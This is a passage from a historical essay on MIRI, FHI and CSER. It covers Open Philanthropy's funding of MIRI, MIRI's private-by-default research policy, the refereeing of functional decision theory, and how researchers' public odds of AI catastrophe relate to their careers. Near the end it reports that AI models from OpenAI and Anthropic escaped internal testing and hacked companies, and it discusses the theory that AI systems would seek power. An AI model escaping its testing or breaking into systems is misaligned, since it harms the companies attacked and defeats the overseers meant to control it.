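An enthusiastic review would be much better evidence and would raise the figure to 75%, but only if the donor asks just one reviewer. If twelve people reviewed the work independently, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one of them was enthusiastic even if MIRI had achieved nothing.

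The calculation matters because a single enthusiastic reviewer did persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI more money. The fifth result was "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π should think a distant digit equally likely to be a 3 or a 5, although the answer is already fixed. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) reports a very positive review of this work by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so excited by MIRI's research. It awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before, though most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical.

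Open Philanthropy also increased its funding because it worried less that people would take a large grant as a special endorsement of MIRI. By 2017 it had funded several other groups working on AI safety. It knew that other donors were watching, and in 2016 it had chosen $500,000 partly because that sum would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI".

Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that it would be very worrying to build advanced AI without understanding it. But he put the chance that MIRI's main line of research would turn out very helpful at around 10%, largely because he expected other approaches to be enough. He also expected that more AI researchers would have noticed the research if it were good basic science. Several of them had taken up other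 problems that MIRI had raised, so they were not simply ignoring MIRI.

Later grants to MIRI depended less on reviews of particular papers, and by 2020 there was also much less for reviewers to read. Open Philanthropy (2019) gave a further $2.65 million over two years. In 2020 it awarded $7.7 million, explaining that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

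### Private by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would not release most new results unless it had a particular reason to. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default". The policy covered a new programme, begun in 2017, that looked for a way to build AI whose reasoning people could understand from the start.

Part of the argument, which MIRI's staff had also made to Karnofsky in 2011, was that knowledge about building AI could help the wrong people. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic uses an upper and a lower limit instead of a single number, so that rounding errors cannot mislead anyone. It makes calculations safer but no faster. Probability theory began as a way to think more clearly, but it later became central to machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own ideas would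 resemble.

Soares also had more practical reasons. Researchers who worried about where an idea might lead were avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. Explaining half-formed ideas also took time, and readers often misunderstood them. Soares apologised for his academic papers, which he thought explained poorly what had confused him and how the result helped. He knew of no AI journal or conference where a researcher could simply report being less confused than before.

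Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, that outsiders would give it less useful criticism, and that donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. He expected most of these disadvantages to affect MIRI in full, but wrote that it could now accept them, partly because money had become less of an obstacle. Open Philanthropy's grants, which followed an attempt to evaluate MIRI's research, had therefore helped it do work that almost nobody could check.

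It is hard to say whether the secrecy prevented any harm. MIRI worried easily. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled that it had anxiously checked that logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, though the work involved no practical engineering. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction. But the new programme involved writing software and might have been closer to practice.

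MIRI could have had the new programme checked while keeping it secret. Christiano and Dewey had reviewed logical induction in 2016 while it was confidential, and MIRI could have asked a few trusted outsiders to review the new programme in the same way and tell donors in general terms what they thought. Soares did leave open sharing results with selected groups.

### A theory that went to referees

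MIRI continued to publish on decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Dewey was pretty sure this work was a significant step forward, mainly from talking to a few philosophers who had examined it. But few professional philosophers had adopted it, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication.

Yudkowsky and Soares call their theory functional decision theory. Imagine two identical copies of a computer program in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing.

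Causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, tells an agent to consider only what its own action will cause. Nothing that happens in one room affects the other. If p is the chance that the other copy cooperates, then

- cooperating is worth 2p, and
- defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p.

Defecting is worth exactly $1 more whatever p is, so both copies defect and get $1 each.

Functional decision theory starts from the fact that both copies are running the same calculation, so they must reach the same answer. The agent should therefore ask which answer would be best for the calculation to give. "Cooperate" leads to $2 and "defect" to $1, so both copies cooperate.

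Evidential decision theory, an older rival, also recommends cooperating here, because cooperating is good evidence that the other copy will do the same. But it can go wrong when an action is a sign of something bad without causing it. If a gene caused both lung disease and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself were harmless, the theory could still recommend giving up smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a rule that gets both cases right.

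Their rule has a gap. A program of this kind can give only one answer to a given question, so if it in fact cooperates, "the program defects" is mathematically impossible, like 7 being an even number. Researchers have no generally accepted account of what would follow if it were true. Soares had acknowledged the difficulty in 2016 and hoped that MIRI's work on probabilities for mathematical statements would help.

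Yudkowsky and Soares put their paper online in 2017 and submitted it to a philosophy journal. One referee, the University of Edinburgh philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, recommended major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of them, so the editors rejected it. In December 2018 Schwarz took the unusual step of publishing his criticisms on his blog, to explain why few academic philosophers had accepted the theory.

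He thought a paper should make a significant point, explain it clearly, relate it correctly to earlier work and support it with coherent arguments. He wrote that this one did only the first. He kept these complaints separate from his belief that the theory was false, which would not have been a good reason to reject the paper.

Schwarz illustrated his objection with a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can predict a refusal. Schwarz replied that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid the threat and should obviously pay. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that people who reason this way are the ones who get blackmailed.

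The main argument for functional decision theory was that agents who follow it do better. Schwarz described a case in which they do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. Following it therefore means having children, so he has them and is miserable. A man in the same position who follows causal decision theory stays childless and is happy.

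A defender can answer that Schwarz has left out the sons who were never born because their fathers reasoned causally. Schwarz compares people who are already in the situation, while Yudkowsky and Soares also consider how likely each kind of person is to get into it. One can accept that engineers should build machines that refuse blackmail and still deny that refusing is rational once someone has made the threat.

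In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected in the field, published a paper closely related to the rejected one, "Cheating Death in Damascus", which Soares wrote with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher. This suggests that the rejection may not mean philosophers would not listen to outsiders, though the experiments on referees described earlier give some reason to suspect it.

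"Cheating Death in Damascus" takes its title from a story in which a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already chosen where to wait, based on a very reliable prediction of what the man will do. Causal decision theory gives him no stable advice. Once he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think Death is waiting there, so Damascus looks better, and once he decides to stay, Aleppo looks better. Functional decision theory treats the prediction as depending on the same reasoning as the choice. Death will therefore be wherever the man goes, so if the journey costs anything, he should stay.

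Levinstein and Soares admitted that a complete theory would need an account of mathematical impossibilities, which they did not have. The two submissions suggest that the theory was not too strange for a leading journal, and that a co-author who knew what philosophers expected may have made a large difference. The comparison is not a fair test, though, because the papers, the journals and probably the referees' standards differed.

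Refereeing helped MIRI in both fields by exposing a gap in a proof, a confusing presentation and a counterexample that the theory's supporters needed to answer. It helped much less with the question donors cared about, which was whether the work would make AI safer. The *Journal of Philosophy*'s referees did not need to judge whether functional decision theory would do so, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers, who did, were partly guessing about what future AI would be like.

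### MIRI's own verdict

MIRI judged its private research before outsiders could. In December 2020, the same year it received its largest grant, it announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it MIRI's main work. When MIRI turned to policy in 2024, one reader praised the "impressive epistemic humility" the change must have taken.

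MIRI's admission that its research programme failed is believable because an institute that depends on donations has good reason to hide a failure. The admission also partly supports Open Philanthropy's advisers, who had doubted that MIRI's approach would help if powerful AI came from deep learning. But the advisers had reviewed MIRI's earlier mathematical work and never assessed the later programme that failed. Because MIRI kept most of that programme private, other researchers cannot tell whether its ideas were wrong or whether a different team could have made them work.

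## How far each institute could go in its claims

Referees can check MIRI's proofs for gaps, but nobody can check an estimate of humanity's chance of destroying itself in the same way. People at all three institutes have still discussed the odds in public, with some declining to give a figure and others nearly certain of disaster. MIRI made the strongest claims about AI, as one would expect of an institute with no university's reputation to protect, but one of the boldest figures came from Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal who co-founded CSER.

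### Odds and remedies

In *Our Final Century* (2003), published nine years before he helped found CSER, Martin Rees put the odds that present civilisation would survive to 2100 at "no better than 50-50". Tickell, in a review of the book titled *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, wondered whether this was right and said he had more faith in human ingenuity. The book's subtitle, *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, is more alarming than Rees's estimate, since a civilisation can collapse without everyone dying.

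Rees was mostly afraid of engineered diseases and attacks on computer networks. In an article for Times Higher Education that year, he warned that a single "fanatic or weirdo" might soon be able to do enormous damage. He gave no odds there, proposed no particular remedy and did not discuss AI.

Nick Bostrom had been almost as bold in 2002, while at Yale. He wrote that, in his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He wanted more research and international cooperation, and as a last resort he accepted a pre-emptive attack on a country that insisted on developing lethal nanotechnology.

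By 2013 Nick Bostrom had run FHI for eight years and was writing more carefully. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* he called estimates of 10–20% existential risk this century "fairly typical" among people who had examined the question, but said the most reasonable estimate might be substantially higher or lower.

Huw Price gave no probability when Cambridge announced CSER in 2012. He expected intelligence to escape "the constraints of biology" in this century or the next, and said that nobody could predict the result with certainty. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) reports that he thought this uncertainty made it dangerous to dismiss the worry. He asked only for research. In his 2013 essay, he borrowed Jaan Tallinn's comparison of such research to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even when an accident is unlikely.

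Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises their position as almost certain doom. They want an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

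| Who and when | Where they worked | What might happen | Odds | What they urged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yale | Existential disaster, no deadline | At least 25% | Research, cooperation, force as a last resort |
| Rees, 2003 | Cambridge | Present civilisation ends by 2100 | At least 50% | No particular remedy in his article |
| Price, 2012 | Cambridge | Harm from machines that outgrow human control | None given | Research |
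| Bostrom, 2013 | Oxford | Existential catastrophe this century | 10–20% "fairly typical" | Making prevention a global priority |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | MIRI | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence | Almost certain | A worldwide ban |

These odds are for different events. Bostrom's figures include disasters that kill nobody, while Rees counted collapses from which humanity might recover. Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate applies only if somebody builds the machine, so they would give humanity a much better chance under a ban.

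Rees and Bostrom also spoke as individuals, not for their institutes. In its announcement, the University of Cambridge said only that technology "might" pose extinction risks. CSER could hardly have published a single figure, because its founders disagreed about which dangers were serious. MIRI, however, spoke as an institute when it warned in 2024 that safety research would very probably come too late.

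### Does a post make people cautious?

One explanation for why MIRI made stronger claims than the university institutes is that a professor who predicts the end of the world may lose the respect of colleagues, while an outsider has less of it to lose. The other explanation is that cautious people choose universities and people who are certain don't bother with them. Universities also do some of this sorting, since Oxford's appointment rules would have made it very hard for FHI to hire Yudkowsky.

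If the first explanation is right, we would expect people to change what they say when they change jobs. Bostrom gave a figure of "at least 25%" at Yale and cited other people's estimates of 10–20% at Oxford, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was at a university both times and the earlier figure had no deadline. Someone could consistently expect a 15% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 30% chance eventually.

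His views since leaving Oxford are even harder to explain as ones he had previously been too cautious to state. In 2024 he told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift in my thinking". Two years later he argued that even a high risk of catastrophe from superintelligence could be worth taking.

His simplest calculation supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A superintelligence that went well might cure ageing and hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching the machine kills everyone at once, launching it gives people more years on average when

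(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

If medicine adds only 20 years of life, the limit is much lower, at 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also considers delaying the launch while researchers make the machine safer. In most of his examples the best delay is no more than a few years, but he recommends never launching if the initial risk is extreme and safety research makes no progress.

The result depends on counting only people alive now. If future generations count, Bostrom's earlier work implies that a very long delay could be worthwhile for a small reduction in risk. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set that analysis aside and may never do it, and he warns that other important factors are missing.

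The mathematician Olle Häggström had long admired Bostrom but was shocked by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that most people would not accept a large chance of dying soon in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and that Bostrom never asks whether humanity would consent. He also suspects that the narrow scope lets Bostrom disown the recommendation if anyone complains. The worry is fair, since politicians might take the paper literally, but Bostrom states the restriction plainly, starting with the title.

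In 2002 Bostrom already thought it desirable to get superintelligence early because it would help against other dangers. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a 2003 reply to critics, he called it "very far from obvious" that machine intelligence would increase overall risk, or that slowing it down would make it safer. Oxford may have affected his tone, but he does not seem to have been concealing views like Yudkowsky's.

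Rees also counts against the idea that standing makes people cautious in their claims. He had more standing to lose than anyone else at the three institutes, yet he gave civilisation even odds of surviving and became president of the Royal Society two years later. Frickel and Gross would predict this.

Rees has been much less worried about AI. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, Rees (2015) expected a post-human future but called scientists "rotten forecasters". According to the podcast Keen On America, he was still "very skeptical" about an AI takeover after Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel prize in 2024. He thought it more likely that a failure of electricity or computer networks would bring society down within "two or three days". He probably believes this and is not playing down the danger to avoid ridicule, which does not seem to worry him. In an August 2025 interview titled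 "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", which Faggella describes in *Martin Rees*, he presented humanity as a stepping stone to intelligence that somebody designs.

Price was not timid either, as his support for cold fusion showed. He declined to give a numerical estimate of the danger from AI, probably for the reason he gave, which was that he was not an expert.

### People who changed employer

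AI companies provide more cases, because their staff have money at stake as well as reputation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon was two months from receiving his equity when he resigned from Anthropic. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. His case fits the first explanation, since he gave his warning as he was leaving.

But Fortune (2026) reports that two people still working at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said. Their jobs did not keep them quiet, but Anthropic had always presented itself as the company most concerned about safety, so agreeing with Coxon was less of a break with their employer than it would have been elsewhere.

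Hinton left Google in 2023 after becoming deeply concerned about AI, according to Fortune. Because his opinion and his employment changed at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much leaving freed him to speak.

Paul Christiano is a better test because his warnings became more alarming as he took a job at OpenAI's nonprofit. He had reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, and had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that researchers would make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he announced that he was joining the nonprofit's safety team and warned that "most people could die". He now saw a meaningful risk of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term".

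These people seem to have said what they believed, and their beliefs changed more than their freedom to express them. The evidence is biased, though, because it leaves out anyone who kept quiet to protect a career.

### A bold claim from Cambridge

In 2022 Luke Kemp of CSER and ten colleagues published "Climate Endgame" in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They argued that researchers had dangerously neglected the possibility of climate change causing worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They did not estimate the probability of either outcome, but they proposed a research programme and asked the UN's climate panel for a special report on catastrophic warming.

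This was a bold claim for university researchers to make, since most climate scientists avoid talk of extinction. But it has the same form as Price's 2012 claim about AI: the danger is possible, few people have studied it, and somebody should. Referees can approve that without deciding how likely extinction is, and a university can defend it even if the danger turns out to be small. Yudkowsky and Soares need readers to accept much more, because a worldwide ban would be an extraordinary measure to take against a mere possibility.

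Several of Kemp's co-authors were prominent climate scientists, whose reputations also gave the paper credibility. CSER's founders had hoped to give neglected subjects in general the same kind of credibility.

### What funders and colleagues would tolerate

Kemp had a much harder time when he criticised his own field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) attacked what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at FHI, so the criticism came from inside both university institutes. She and Kemp argued that the field's best-known work combined three unusual beliefs: that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, that the right action is whatever produces the most total well-being, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly.

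Cremer and Kemp's complaint applies to probability estimates as well as ethics. They point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Most people would probably find the comparison bizarre. A reader who sees "20% existential risk" may therefore be more frightened than the definition justifies. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from what an ideal future would be like, and the public to have a say in decisions about risk.

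They also described how few funders the field had, naming Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Elon Musk, who sat on CSER's advisory board. In a later essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that effective altruists "funded, populated, and driven" the field. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of Open Philanthropy's staff belonged to it.

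When the paper came out, Cremer described its history in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The paper had gone through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, around half of whom she and Kemp had chosen because they expected scepticism. The two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer did not know whether this fear was justified.

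Several funders replied that it was not. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, apologised for what the two had gone through and offered to help fund detailed criticism. Another grant-maker promised that the paper would not count against the authors or their institutes. A third wrote that whoever had told the authors that funders would be upset did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

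The funders deserve credit for these promises, and Cremer's post gives no example of a funder punishing anyone. But the promises came after publication, when the authors had already taken the risk. A researcher on a two-year contract cannot find out in advance how a funder will react and may quietly choose another subject, so fear of funders can restrict a field even if they are tolerant.

Other readers thought the reviewers were hostile because the paper was weak. One complained that it covered too many topics and often cited a source where it should have made an argument. In particular, this reader said, it suggested that banning dangerous technologies might be simpler than speeding up some and slowing others, without properly addressing why its opponents thought bans so difficult. Cremer reported that reviewers who identified strongly with effective altruism disliked the paper most. Their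 dislike could have come from loyalty or from knowing the counterarguments best.

The same commenter argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong ideas that would do harm if people believed them. Others found this alarming and said people should answer bad ideas and never suppress them. One reader made an exception for instructions on building weapons, which was reasonable but had nothing to do with Cremer and Kemp's paper.

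Kemp could warn of extinction in a leading journal, but he lost friends for questioning his colleagues' philosophy. His two papers suggest that the field's limits had little to do with how frightening a claim was. MIRI probably has a similar limit. Its donors give because they think AI is extremely dangerous, so its staff can predict doom without losing their income. A MIRI researcher who concluded that AI was fairly safe would be contradicting the institute's case for donations.

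### Ten per cent in ten years

By late 2026, people with conventional careers were making claims that had once come from outsiders. Hubinger's personal estimate put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

A rough conversion makes this comparable with the older figures. If the risk is the same in every decade, a probability p over n decades is equivalent to

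1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

in each one. Rees's even odds in 2003 come to about 7% a decade. The 10–20% that Bostrom called typical in 2013 comes to between 1.2% and 2.5%, so Hubinger's estimate is at least four times as high. The comparison flatters the older figures, if anything, because they included disasters that some people would survive. The assumption of constant risk is crude, however. Someone who expects superhuman AI soon may think that most of the danger lies in the next few years.

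Experts have not agreed on a figure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one. But a senior researcher at a leading company can now give a figure like Hubinger's under his own name.

Near certainty is still less respectable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 2026 essay that some "doomers" used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Häggström objected that Amodei himself expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly within the year.

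### Did the institutes move opinion?

The timing suggests that leading AI researchers came to take extinction risk seriously mainly because of progress in AI itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultra-intelligent machine" as humanity's last invention, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been warning about such machines since the early 2000s. Most AI researchers took little notice. Leading figures in the field signed the 2023 statement on extinction, described in The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, six months after ChatGPT appeared. Hinton said AI had developed even faster than he had expected.

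Events in the summer of 2026 made the danger easier to imagine. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked companies. It also covers July's nationwide protests against data centres and an open letter calling for control over the pace of AI development. The public had therefore heard a good deal about AI getting out of control before Coxon resigned.

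The institutes had more influence on what people concluded from these events. Häggström ranks Bostrom among the thinkers who most affected his views on AI. He credits early work by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with the theory that machines with very different goals would all seek power and resources. Amodei also treats this theory as the intellectual basis for the pessimists' conclusion, though he rejects that conclusion. Without the theory, people might have seen a model breaking out of a test as an ordinary security failure.

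MIRI and FHI also trained some of the people who now speak from inside AI companies. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Jan Leike spent time at FHI, then helped create the standard method for training language models with human feedback, and later joined Anthropic too. Ough credits FHI with producing a generation of researchers and leaders at the main AI companies.

CSER's part in this is harder to see. CSER claimed in its submission to the REF, the national assessment of British university research, that it had changed international norms on publishing AI research and inspired a campaign for a law to protect future generations. Universities have an incentive to make such claims sound impressive because the assessment affects their funding. Even if CSER's claims are accurate, they concern how governments and researchers handle risk in general. CSER's most famous founder still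 doubted that AI would take over when many of the people building it were becoming more afraid.
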